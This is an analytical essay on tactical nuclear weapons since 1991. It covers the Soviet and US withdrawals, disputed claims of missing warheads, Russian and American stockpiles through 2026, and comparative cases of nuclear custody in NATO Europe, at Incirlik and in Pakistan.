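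This help came too late for most of the tactical withdrawal. The United States and Russia signed the legal agreement needed for the aid on 17 June 1992, six weeks after the last tactical weapon had left Ukraine. By December the United States had spent less than $22 million of the first $400 million. The National Security Archive therefore overstates Nunn-Lugar's role when it says that no Soviet warhead leaked, "much to the credit" of the programme. The Soviet army, and then the Russian army, moved the tactical warheads to Russia, mostly with its own equipment. The prospect of aid may have encouraged the new governments to cooperate, and the programme did much more in later years, when it helped remove strategic weapons and protect nuclear material.

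### The American withdrawals

The United States had an easier task, because one government owned and guarded its weapons throughout. On 18 December 1991 the South Korean president, Roh Tae-woo, announced that there were no nuclear weapons in his country. On 2 July 1992 Bush announced that all American ground-launched tactical weapons had returned from Europe and Asia to the United States, and that the Navy had removed its tactical weapons from ships and attack submarines. Only Air Force bombs remained in Europe. The total American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch describes as the largest reduction in so short a time in the country's history.

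The Russian navy took longer. The Commonwealth's command said on 9 May 1992 that the Black Sea Fleet no longer had nuclear weapons, and Russian defence sources said the same of the Pacific Fleet in November. In February 1993 the defence ministry announced that all the navy's tactical weapons were in storage.

### Claims of missing warheads

In March 1992, before the transfers had ended, press reports claimed that tactical warheads from Kazakhstan had reached Iran. Zelentsov, who was responsible for the transfers, denied on 17 March that any warheads were missing. His denial was weak evidence because he would have been blamed for a loss, but nobody has produced a warhead or a reliable witness to support the reports.

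The best-known claim of missing weapons came from Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had been secretary of Russia's Security Council for a few months in 1996. In May 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that he had ordered a search for nuclear bombs small enough to fit in a suitcase, and that his staff had found only 48 of 132. In September he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that more than 100 of about 250 were not under the army's control. He said he did not know whether they had been destroyed, stored, sold or stolen.

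Russian officials rejected the claim. Some said all of Russia's nuclear weapons were secure, while others said the country had never had bombs of this kind. Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to Yeltsin, contradicted the second denial, saying he had met people who had designed such bombs for the KGB. If the KGB had its own bombs, the defence ministry's records might never have included them, and the ministry's officers could have been honest when they said nothing was missing.

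Lebed's changing figures weaken his story. In four months the total he gave almost doubled, and the share he said was missing fell from 64 per cent to about 40 per cent. He also had a political career to rebuild after Yeltsin dismissed him. But officials had their own reasons to deny a loss, and their denials were inconsistent.

A bomb can be "missing" because it has left the army's possession or because it is in a guarded store but recorded wrongly. The removals of 1990 left such poor records that a search in 1996 could easily have failed to find weapons that nobody had stolen. Lebed's uncertainty is consistent with either poor records or theft, so his claim needed to be checked against the records of production and dismantling.

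### What can the lack of a confirmed theft prove?

The National Security Archive states flatly that none of the 250 warheads Cheney worried about in December 1991 fell into other hands. That claim is stronger than what is known, which is that nobody has confirmed a theft. No stolen Soviet warhead has exploded, and no government has shown that it recovered one.

The lack of any known theft since 1991 is strong evidence against hundreds of scattered thefts, but very weak evidence against one or two. Suppose that each stolen warhead had only a 5 per cent chance of coming to light over the years, through an arrest, an informer, a sale or an explosion, and that these chances were independent. The chance that *k* thefts would all stay hidden is then 0.95ᵏ, which is 95 per cent for one theft, about 1 per cent for the 84 bombs in Lebed's first claim, and about three in a million for Cheney's 250.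 The evidence is also weaker if a single group took many weapons and hid them together, because the chances of discovery would no longer be independent.

A Soviet warhead stolen in 1991 would be less dangerous today because it might no longer work as designed, though a thief could still have tried to use the uranium or plutonium inside it. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian expert, wrote in 1994 that Soviet warheads had a permitted service life of 12 years, which a warhead stolen in 1991 would have passed long ago.

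A count of the weapons would be stronger evidence than the silence, but outsiders have no reliable starting figure. For Ukraine alone, Kravchuk spoke of 2,200 tactical weapons, Budjeryn gives 2,600, Popadiuk about 3,000, and RFE/RL cites estimates of 2,800 to 4,200. The lowest and highest figures differ by 2,000 warheads, far more than anyone has claimed were lost in the whole Soviet Union. The uncertainty is greater for portable bombs, which would probably have been classed with the nuclear mines, and even the NRDC had no number for those.

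Russia's leaders also had reasons not to provide a public count. On 16 March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian nuclear weapons in order to put the weapons under American control. Russian officials could compare their production records with the warheads in storage and those already dismantled, but foreign governments would have to rely on what they reported.

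## Did the restraint last?

The cuts have lasted better than the commitments behind them. Russia probably has about a tenth of the tactical warheads that the Soviet Union had in 1991, and the United States has far fewer than Russia. But in 2004 Russia said it was no longer bound by its pledges. The Russian army now has short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and Russia has been preparing a nuclear depot in Belarus. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, 35 years after Bush ordered its earlier ones ashore.

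### What counted as central storage?

Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised to send many of the warheads they did not destroy to central storage. As Sokov and Potter explain, it soon became clear that the American and Russian governments meant different things by this. The Americans meant a place far from the bases that housed the ships, aircraft and missiles, while the Russians meant any store under the 12th GUMO, wherever it was. A bunker inside a naval base could therefore qualify, even if the submarines that would fire its torpedoes were moored nearby.

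The distance between a warhead store and the pier determines how quickly a navy can rearm its ships. Warheads in a remote store would have to travel a long way by rail or road, and foreign satellites might notice. Trucks could probably bring them from a bunker on the base within hours. Vladimir Verkhovtsev, then head of the 12th GUMO, said in 2007 that Russia no longer had tactical weapons on its ships and submarines but could put them back "if necessary". Bush had reserved the same right by limiting his naval pledge to "normal circumstances", so the dispute was about how fast the weapons could return.

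The Russian definition made some sense as a way to prevent theft, because a specialised directorate was likely to guard warheads better than a fleet would. But Russia took years to meet it. The navy's tactical weapons were reportedly all in storage by February 1993, but the 12th GUMO only began to take over the armed services' weapons five years later, so until then a warhead removed from a ship could still be in the navy's possession.

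In May 2005 Russia told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that all its tactical weapons were inside the country and "concentrated at central storage facilities" of the defence ministry, according to the Arms Control Association. That may well have been true by the Russian definition, but without a list of the sites, nobody abroad could tell how many of the weapons were also in central storage as the Americans understood it.

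### Checking a fraction without a total

Like Yeltsin's fractions, Russia's later progress reports came without a published total. Since 2004 Russian officials have regularly said that the country has cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent, but they have not said how many warheads there were in 1991 or how many are left.

Even if inspectors had found 5,000 warheads in 2004, they could not have tested the claim without knowing how many the Soviet Union had started with. The cut would have been 77 per cent from Arbatov's figure of 21,700, enough to make the claim true, but 67 per cent from the NRDC's 15,000, too little to do so. Inspectors would also have needed Russia's production records, and the parties would have had to agree on whether a warhead counted as "cut" when it left service or only when a plant had taken it apart.

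Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia had committed itself to removing all tactical weapons from the ground forces, and that the cuts were 50 per cent in the air force, 60 per cent in the missile defence troops and 30 per cent on the navy's nuclear submarines. Applying these percentages to the 1991 estimates for each service gives a total cut of 62 per cent using Arbatov's numbers and 63 per cent using the NRDC's. That is close to the 64 per cent that Verkhovtsev said the two leaders had promised, but well below the 75 per cent he said Russia had achieved. He was probably listing the promises, although his wording made some of them sound like cuts already made.

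The missing baseline also affects judgements of the initiatives as a whole. Sokov and Potter credit them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons from the two sides combined, which is possible only if the Soviet stockpile was near the top of the range of estimates. With the NRDC's figure, the total would be below 20,000.

### Promises and statements, 1997 to 2018

In 1997 NATO and Russia set up a joint council and began exchanging percentages through it, though not numbers of warheads. Even this exchange ended after NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. Clinton and Yeltsin had also agreed in 1997 that talks on a third START treaty would deal with tactical weapons, but Corin records that those consultations ended without result in autumn 2000.

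Both countries were late in destroying their weapons. The United States had planned to finish by 1998 but extended the deadline twice and finished in 2003, apparently because of cost and the limited capacity of its dismantling plants. Russia's first deadline was 2000. That year its delegation told an NPT conference that Russia had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives, but in April 2004 another Russian delegation described the work as only "almost complete" and blamed a shortage of money and technical capacity.

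Six months later, in October 2004, a spokesman for the Russian Foreign Ministry called the initiatives a gesture of goodwill and said that Russia did not consider itself bound by them. The statement had no legal effect and did not stop the destruction of the weapons. Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely finished the promised cuts two or three years later.

The statement did make it easier for Moscow to refuse to answer questions. In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly how far it had got with destroying its nuclear shells, mines and air-defence warheads. The same month, Russia made further talks on tactical weapons conditional on the removal of American bombs from Europe. NATO would not agree, and the talks did not take place.

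The United States made one more large cut on its own. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to retire the nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles that the Navy had kept in storage since the early 1990s. Handler had counted 320 of them in 2001. The Joint Chiefs had proposed eliminating the missiles in September 1991.

Russia had disowned the initiatives in 2004, but in February 2018 its Foreign Ministry said that they "remain fully relevant for us today". Sokov and Potter could see no reason for the change. But the ministry was responding to a new American review of nuclear policy, which had proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, and praising the old pledges may have been a way of criticising that plan. Neither the 2004 statement nor the 2018 one had much visible effect on Russia's warheads.

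### Russia's tactical weapons in 2026

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia had about 1,794 tactical warheads in March 2026. The same month, US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put the number at "up to 2,000". The independent estimate is higher than a year earlier mainly because the analysts revised it after the American figure came out. They have limited confidence in their estimate. Nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers does not show how many nuclear warheads there are.

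The table compares their estimate with the two estimates for 1991. The last column shows the share that Yeltsin had promised to destroy.

| Tactical warheads | 1991 (Arbatov) | 1991 (NRDC) | 2026 (Kristensen and colleagues) | Reduction since 1991 | Promised destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 5,000 | 3,400 | 767 | 77–85% | 33% |
| Air force | 7,000 | 4,000 | 488 | 88–93% | 50% |
| Ground forces and air and missile defence | 9,700 | 7,600 | 539 | 93–94% | 82–85% |
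| Total | 21,700 | 15,000 | 1,794 | 88–92% | 62% |

On these figures, Russia's total cuts go well beyond what it promised. It has about 1,020 retired warheads that it has not yet dismantled, but even if all of them were tactical, the reduction since 1991 would be at least 81 per cent. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted that the Russian tactical stockpile would grow, and in 2022 some intelligence officials were rumoured to expect it to double by 2030. As of March 2026, the State Department had seen no sign of a large increase.

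The army's weapons are the main exception. Gorbachev promised to destroy all nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia had eliminated its ground-launched warheads. Yet the State Department's recent list of Russian tactical weapons includes nuclear mines and warheads for ground-launched missiles. Crews of one such missile, the mobile, short-range Iskander, took part in a nuclear exercise in 2024. If the mines date from Soviet times, Russia did not keep its promise. New warheads for the Iskander would not break the wording of the 1991 pledge, which did not forbid new types, but they would restore the nuclear role the army gave up.

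Russia still seems to store its tactical warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. In December 2024 Vladimir Putin said it was important to keep tactical nuclear forces "on constant alert". It is unclear whether he meant the warheads or only the launchers, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally mounts the warheads.

### Have the weapons returned to Belarus?

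In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia had adapted ten Belarusian Su-25 aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and had sent Iskander launchers to Belarus. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, said in December 2023 that the shipments of nuclear weapons were complete. A year later he said the country had "dozens" of Russian warheads.

By March 2026 there was still no conclusive public evidence of warheads in Belarus. Satellite images showed extensive work at a Cold War depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus. The depot had four layers of fencing, a guarded entrance and air-defence positions, but its railway line and loading platform were not quite finished. Russia would most likely bring in warheads by rail, so the unfinished line is a reason to doubt Lukashenko's claim that deliveries were completed in 2023. He might still be right if the first warheads came by air or road.

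New apartment blocks near the depot would probably house staff of the 12th GUMO. That suggests Russia means to keep custody of any warheads itself, although Belarusian crews could deliver some of them. Belarus also hosts Russia's Oreshnik, a longer-range missile that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that if there are now nuclear warheads in Belarus, Russia has deployed them abroad for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

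### American weapons and the end of New START

The United States had 100 to 120 nuclear bombs in Europe in January 2026, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, down from about 700 after NATO's decision in October 1991 to halve the stock. The United States has therefore removed more than four-fifths of the bombs left after that decision, although no president had promised to do so. The remaining bombs are in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly Britain.

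By January 2025 the United States had replaced the bombs that remained with a newer model, the B61-12. A guidance kit in its tail lets it destroy a target with a smaller explosion. Britain plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry the B61-12, which would give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998.

Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that Russia has about ten times as many tactical nuclear weapons as the United States. Combined with the Russian estimate, that ratio implies an American total of roughly 180.

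The new naval missile would add to this total. Kristensen and Korda say that developing it directly violates a pledge Bush made in his State of the Union address of 28 January 1992, but this is doubtful because Corin's summary of the address mentions no such promise. The nearest measure that day was an end to production of the advanced cruise missile, a weapon for bombers. The relevant commitment is Bush's naval pledge of September 1991, which covered only what ships and attack submarines carry in normal circumstances. Developing the missile would not break that pledge, but routinely sending it to sea would.

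Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Robert Kadlec, a Pentagon official, told members of Congress in 2026 that work on additional short-range nuclear options would use "the existing stockpile and existing platforms". By August the Pentagon was preparing new guidance that would give tactical weapons a larger role, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and recommended new ground-launched and air-launched cruise missiles. A ground-launched nuclear missile would bring back a type of weapon that the United States gave up completely in 1991.

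The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, was signed in 2010 and expired on 5 February 2026. It never covered tactical weapons, but it required each side to report its numbers of deployed strategic warheads and launchers, and analysts used those reports to estimate the Russian arsenal. Russia stopped supplying its data in 2023.

On the day New START expired, President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Six days later Russian officials said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Like the pledges of 1991, this offer needed no treaty, but this time the other side did not respond in kind. A State Department official rejected it and called New START a "bad deal".

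American officials want any new agreement to cover tactical weapons. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's larger number of them an "intolerable disadvantage" in a speech on 6 February, quoted in Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In written testimony to the Senate in March, DiNanno (2026) suggested the end of New START might make talks on them possible. But Russia has rejected limits on these weapons, saying it needs them to offset the stronger conventional forces of the United States and NATO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. In August 2026 a Russian official said the two governments were not in contact on nuclear arms control.

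### Did the initiatives fail?

Critics can argue that Washington traded weapons for promises it could not enforce. The United States gave up its nuclear shells, short-range missiles and eventually its tactical naval weapons, while Russia kept a much larger tactical arsenal, avoided inspections and gave its army a nuclear role again.

Most of the present imbalance in tactical weapons seems to come from later American decisions that the initiatives did not require, such as retiring the Tomahawks. In 1991 the Soviet Union had two to three times as many tactical weapons as the United States, which had 7,165. By 2001, when both sides had made most of their promised cuts, Handler estimated that Russia had 3,590 and the United States 1,670, still a ratio of about two to one. The gap widened to ten to one only afterwards, when the Russian number fell by half and the American one by almost nine-tenths.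 Some of the change may reflect different ways of counting stored weapons.

American officials who took part in the initiatives also reject the charge of failure. They argue that Bush's government would have made its cuts alone, so everything Moscow did in return was a gain. This is a good answer to the complaint that Russia cheated the United States, because the Army's shells and missiles had little military value left. It is less convincing as a measure of success. By that standard the initiatives would have succeeded even if Gorbachev had done nothing, whereas Bush's advisers had challenged Moscow to act and wanted a response.

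The initiatives helped get tactical weapons out of the other republics within eight months, before anyone lost control of them, but they provided no means of permanently limiting Russia's tactical weapons.

### Did restraint weaken because custody was secure?

By May 1992 no Soviet republic except Russia had tactical nuclear weapons. If Russia had held back only because it feared losing custody, its restraint should have weakened soon afterwards, and in one respect it did. Sokov and Potter write that American and Soviet interests coincided for only a few years, and that by the mid-1990s Russia's position resembled NATO's during the Cold War. NATO had relied on tactical nuclear weapons because it expected to be outnumbered in a conventional war, and now Russia had the weaker conventional forces.

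That explanation does not depend on custody, because Russia's conventional forces would have been weaker than NATO's even if some warheads had still been in Ukraine. Russian officials gave this weakness as their reason for refusing limits, and that reason has probably become stronger because Russia has lost many conventional weapons in the war in Ukraine. Russia also wants to be able to counter China's growing conventional forces, and many of its potential targets are close enough to its borders that it does not need long-range missiles to reach them.

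Russia's handling of its warheads fits the custody explanation even less well. It kept destroying them for about 15 years after the last ones had left Ukraine, and continued after it had disowned the pledges. Scrapping obsolete warheads required little goodwill. But Russia also kept its tactical weapons on its own territory for three decades, and announced the move into Belarus only in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

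Rivalry also seems to explain American policy. The United States had never feared losing custody of its own tactical weapons, so that fear cannot explain why it kept cutting them until 2010 and now plans new ones. Its officials justify the new weapons by citing Russia's and China's short-range nuclear weapons.

Secure custody may still have made it possible for Russia to move nuclear weapons into Belarus. In the autumn of 1991 Moscow could not count on the guards at a depot there, but today Belarus depends heavily on Russia, and Russian troops would probably guard the warheads. Rivalry with NATO gave Putin a reason to deploy the weapons, and he had much less reason than Gorbachev to fear losing control of them.

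## Why has the same fear elsewhere led to locks and guards instead of withdrawal?

The United States had good reason to doubt the custody of its nuclear weapons in allied countries in 1960 and again in 2016, but it left them there both times. Pakistan kept building a short-range missile despite similar warnings about custody. In 1991, control of tactical weapons in the outer republics was a "paramount concern" in Moscow, according to Sokov and Potter, and Moscow brought the weapons back to Russia. Fear of losing custody was present in all four cases, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

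### American weapons on allied aircraft

American law in the 1950s forbade any foreign government to possess an American nuclear weapon, but the United States wanted its NATO allies to be able to fire them. Small American detachments therefore kept the warheads at allied bases, ready to hand them over in wartime. In 1958 officials assured Congress that the warheads would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. Two years later NATO's supreme commander, an American general, put allied strike forces on "Quick Reaction Alert", with complete nuclear weapons aboard some of their planes and missiles. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, complained that nobody had told it until the change was in effect, according to a Pentagon history of nuclear custody that the Nautilus Institute (2015) put online.

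Late in 1960 members of the committee inspected more than 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, accompanied by Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At one air base Agnew saw German fighter-bombers armed with American bombs and asked the young American guard what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The guard was unsure. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) recounts that Agnew told him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it", meaning the bombs. An account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* adds that the guard was 18, alone and armed with a carbine, but leaves open whether the plane was German or Turkish. Agnew was speaking from memory many years later, so the details may not be exact.

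Documents from the time also record the committee's complaint. In a letter to President Kennedy for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the trip, warned of accidents and unauthorised use under a "fictional" system of custody. At a closed hearing of the committee (1962), he said that some allied governments were unstable or had strong Communist parties, and that American custody was "just a token". He feared espionage, sabotage, and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebel officers seized the weapons.

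The State Department was less impressed with the inspection report, writing in a summary published by the National Security Archive that the members found "what many of them hoped to find". They may well have made up their minds before they went to Europe, but the department did not dispute that armed allied planes were standing on the runways.

To improve control, the inspectors asked for coded locks (permissive action links) on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe, at least two American guards with each weapon in transit, and vehicles for moving warheads out in an emergency. For the longer term, they listed six possible custody arrangements, ranging from complete American possession to handing the weapons over to individual allies. None of the six would have removed tactical weapons from Europe, and Holifield told Kennedy that he was not asking for a ban on their use.

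### From a pause to a threefold increase

Kennedy's first response was closer to the 1991 withdrawal. In May 1961 he approved the shipment of more nuclear weapons to American forces abroad but held back those meant for allied forces until his advisers had reviewed NATO's strategy. He wanted to get "the nuclear genie back in the bottle", as the Pentagon history puts it. That autumn, with the Soviet Union threatening the Western position in Berlin, a government paper in the National Security Archive urged officials to speed up work on the locks so that they could take effect during the crisis. It also expressed curiosity about a remark by the NATO commander, Lauris Norstad, on keeping weapons away from front-line units.

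The pause lasted about 15 months. On 1 May 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told Holifield's committee that shipments would resume, according to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). Allied forces had about 500 warheads in 1961 and would have roughly 1,580 by July 1962. When asked about the locks, Gilpatric said they would not be ready before the warheads left.

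He argued that Soviet forces facing the allies had nuclear weapons, and that Washington could hardly ask the Germans to hold part of the front without the weapons that neighbouring armies had. The United States had also sold its allies aircraft and missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and now felt bound to supply the warheads. Gilpatric admitted that this was the wrong way round. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, feared that if Washington backed out, NATO would break up into a series of national nuclear forces.

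Senator Henry Jackson replied that this was proliferation, not dispersal. He asked why the allies' strike aircraft could not carry conventional bombs and leave nuclear missions to American planes. Gilpatric and Bundy thought this would hurt the alliance, but they did hold back some of the most worrying weapons. Turkish strike aircraft got none for the time being, and two-stage weapons, the more powerful hydrogen bombs, were barred from alert aircraft of any nationality.

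Five weeks later, on 6 June, Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American as well as allied. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who distinguished four things a lock might do, in ascending order of difficulty:

1. stop a single deranged person;
2. satisfy the legal and political need for American control;
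3. prevent troops, American or allied, from firing without permission in a crisis or battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that the available equipment would go a long way towards the first and third aims. It could not fully achieve the fourth, which required a weapon that would destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock. The locks therefore gave the least protection against the colonels' revolt that Holifield feared. If help could be sent, they might delay the rebels until it arrived.

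The solution was partly improvised. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. For short-range missiles and the 8-inch artillery shell, crews would keep the weapon's arming plug in a safe designed to destroy its contents. Wiesner expected the widest programme to finish in August 1964, and the government asked Congress for $23.3 million.

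Both sides could accept the locks because a message could undo their effect. A distant headquarters could keep the combination in peacetime and release it to the American officer at the base when war threatened, which would restore the old state of readiness. A withdrawal would have taken weeks to reverse, and every ally would have noticed. Bundy's officials also hoped the locks would make American custody easier to defend in public.

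Even so, Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the September hearing that the United States could be "disarmed in effect" if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield thought the administration had gone too far in putting locks on weapons aboard American ships, where no ally could reach them. Both men accepted that tactical weapons had to stay. Lemnitzer called them of prime importance to the defence of Western Europe. He reported about 26 divisions on the central front, where he wanted at least 30, and saw no lessening of tension with Moscow.

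The Davy Crockett was one of two weapons that were withdrawn. It was a small nuclear projectile that three soldiers could fire up to 2.4 miles from a gun on a jeep. It was too small for a lock, and officials worried that soldiers might fire it without orders in a crisis. Its deployment in West Germany ended in 1967, four years before the US Army gave it up altogether, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of a National Security Archive text. That worry may explain the withdrawal, but the weapon may instead have been withdrawn because it was nearly useless, with no guidance system and such a short range.

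The other was the Jupiter, a medium-range missile and so not a tactical weapon. Holifield's committee had opposed building Jupiter sites in Turkey and suggested submarines with Polaris missiles instead, but the United States deployed the Jupiters anyway. Kennedy removed them in 1963, as he had secretly promised in settling the Cuban missile crisis, and Polaris submarines took over their task. Doubts about custody had existed for more than two years by then, but they had not been enough to get the missiles removed without a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba and a replacement.

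### Incirlik, July 2016

The second American case began on the night of 15 July 2016, when part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkish and American forces share Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey 68 miles from the Syrian border. The base then held an estimated 50 American B61 bombs in 21 vaults, according to The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016).

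During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, a Turkish tanker aircraft took off from Incirlik air base to refuel the F-16s that would bomb the parliament in Ankara. When the coup failed, the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, crossed the tarmac to ask the Americans for asylum, and they refused him. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) bases this account on interviews with people at the base. The authorities arrested Van and 11 others. They also sealed off Incirlik for several hours, stopped all flights out and cut the electricity, so the base ran on generators for almost a week (WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017)). Later that month, protesters gathered outside and demanded that the base be closed.

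The vaults did not depend on a single guard, as the German runway had in 1960. The bombs lay on racks underground, inside protective shelters and a heavily guarded perimeter. Roth explains in *Nuclear Security in Turkey* that American forces were responsible for the bombs. The perimeter had been strengthened before the coup because of the threat of terrorism from Syria. Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs. The general who asked for asylum commanded the surrounding base but not the American guards.

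The coup exposed a different weakness. The guards could keep Turkish soldiers out of the vaults, but they could not fly 50 bombs out of a country that had closed its airspace. The Turkish government also controlled the roads and the main power supply. A withdrawal would have needed its cooperation at the time when it was most suspicious of the base.

The Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, declined to say whether keeping nuclear weapons in Turkey was a good idea. He said only that "everything that we control in Turkey is safe and secure" (Washington Post, quoted in Truthdig's *Turks Briefly Block Access to U.S. Air Base and Nuclear Bombs*). The US government's reasons for keeping the bombs there therefore have to be inferred. Incirlik was closer than any other available base to the war against the Islamic State in Syria, and Turkish officials had promised continued American access (Woolf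 2016, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*). Removing the bombs would also have signaled to Erdoğan that Washington no longer trusted him, two weeks after he had survived a coup attempt.

Military need is the weakest of the possible reasons for keeping American nuclear bombs in Turkey. The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016) described long-standing doubts about the stockpile's usefulness, and the United States had no fighter wing permanently based there to carry the bombs. When relations worsened again in October 2019, the New York Times reported that American officials were reviewing plans to evacuate the bombs, which one official described as Erdoğan's hostages. Some of the bombs are still in Turkey.

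### Pakistan's Nasr missile

On 19 April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a truck-launched missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that the military said could carry a nuclear warhead. A month later militants broke into a naval air base in Karachi, destroyed two patrol aircraft and held out for some 16 hours. The attack showed that militants could get into a well-guarded military site, perhaps with help from inside, though the base is not known to have held nuclear weapons.

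American officials objected more to the missile's deployment in the field than to its numbers. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in March 2016 that battlefield nuclear weapons cannot be made as secure in the field as in storage. With a range of 60 kilometres, the missile has to leave its guarded depot to be of any use against an invading army.

Pakistan responds that the Nasr is under the same control as its long-range weapons. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of all nuclear weapons. A military body, the Strategic Plans Division, runs the system and has its own large security force. Pakistani officials have said that the weapons have coded locks developed in Pakistan. Shahid Khaqan Abbasi, then prime minister, said in New York in September 2017 that the country had no tactical nuclear weapons in the field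 and that its short-range weapons were under the same command as the rest.

If that is accurate, it is a good answer to the fear of theft in peacetime. In a war, however, Pakistan would face the always/never dilemma. If it held back the codes, Indian strikes on its communications could leave the missiles useless, which was Lemnitzer's complaint in 1962. If it sent the codes forward, it would have to trust the officers near the border. Pakistan has an obvious reason not to say which it would choose, since the uncertainty is supposed to help deter India.

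Pakistan built the missile because of Indian plans, widely known as Cold Start, for quick and limited attacks across the border. India has much larger conventional forces, and Pakistani planners doubted that India would believe a threat to destroy its cities in response to a shallow invasion. Khalid Kidwai, who had headed the Strategic Plans Division since its early days, argued in Washington in 2015 that short-range weapons had closed this gap in deterrence. Outside experts have questioned how many tanks a few small warheads would stop, but Pakistan's government, which made the decision, considered the weapon valuable. In August 2025 it announced a new army rocket force with conventional missiles, which may one day do part of the same job.

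### Six conditions for withdrawal

These cases and 1991 suggest six conditions under which fear of losing custody might lead a government to withdraw weapons. The table shows whether each condition held at the time of the decision. For 1991, it considers only the Soviet ground-launched weapons outside Russia, because their custody was most in doubt.

| Condition | Soviet weapons, 1991 | NATO, 1960–62 | Incirlik, 2016 | Nasr, since 2011 |
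|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value left | Yes | No | Probably | No, in Pakistan's view |
| A substitute exists | Yes | In part | Yes | No, in Pakistan's view |
| Rivalry is easing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Technical control looks inadequate | In part | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| The holder can retrieve the weapon | Yes, but not for long | Yes | Only with Turkish help | Yes |
| The other side is expected to follow | Yes: it had moved first | No | No | No |
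| **What happened** | **Withdrawal** | **Locks, and more weapons** | **Guards; bombs stayed** | **Central command; missile kept** |

Only two of the conditions, an easing rivalry and the expectation that the other side would follow, match the outcome in every column. In 1991 Moscow was responding to American cuts already announced. Thirty years earlier, Jackson argued that sending warheads to allies would hurt the chances of an agreement with Moscow on the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody at the briefing suggested that the Soviet army would give up its own warheads if the American ones stayed at home. Russia had refused for years even to discuss its tactical weapons while American bombs were in Europe, and by 2016 its annexation of Crimea had worsened relations. India has not declared any battlefield nuclear weapons that it could withdraw in return for Pakistan withdrawing the Nasr.

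Poor technical control does not predict withdrawal. Control was worst in 1960, when allied pilots sat in nuclear-armed aircraft, and the United States responded by improving it. The time available made a large difference. Wiesner's programme was to take 26 months from Kennedy's order, and the United States could accept that because it did not expect to collapse in the meantime. The Soviet Union lasted only four months after the August coup, and better locks would not have settled which government would hold the codes.

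A government can withdraw only the weapons it is able to retrieve, but the American government could have retrieved its warheads in 1962 and chose to send more. As the case of Incirlik shows, a government can also lose this ability just when it wants to use it. The Soviet General Staff avoided this in the Caucasus by starting its withdrawal in 1990, before the republics there became independent.

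### What four cases can establish

Three counterexamples refute the claim that fear of losing custody always leads to withdrawal. Finding the real cause is much harder, because a condition could match the outcome in all four cases by chance. Suppose that none of the six conditions had any effect, and that each was equally likely to be present or absent in any case, independently of the others. A given condition would then have a one in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes. The chance that at least one of the six would match is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32 per cent. The chance that two or more would match is about 5 per cent. Two do match, but they are better counted as one, because governments that are becoming friendlier are also more likely to expect concessions from each other.

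Other differences between the cases could also explain the outcome. The state that held the weapons was about to disappear only in the 1991 case, and this may matter more than anything in the table. The cases are also not a fair sample, since three of them were included because the weapons stayed.

A sceptic could set aside most of the list and say that governments keep the weapons they need and give up the rest. The Soviet and American armies had little use for nuclear shells after the Warsaw Pact collapsed, while Lemnitzer and Kidwai thought that their weapons might prevent defeat. On this view, fear of losing custody only gives governments a respectable reason to do what they would have done anyway. This simple explanation fits three of the four cases.

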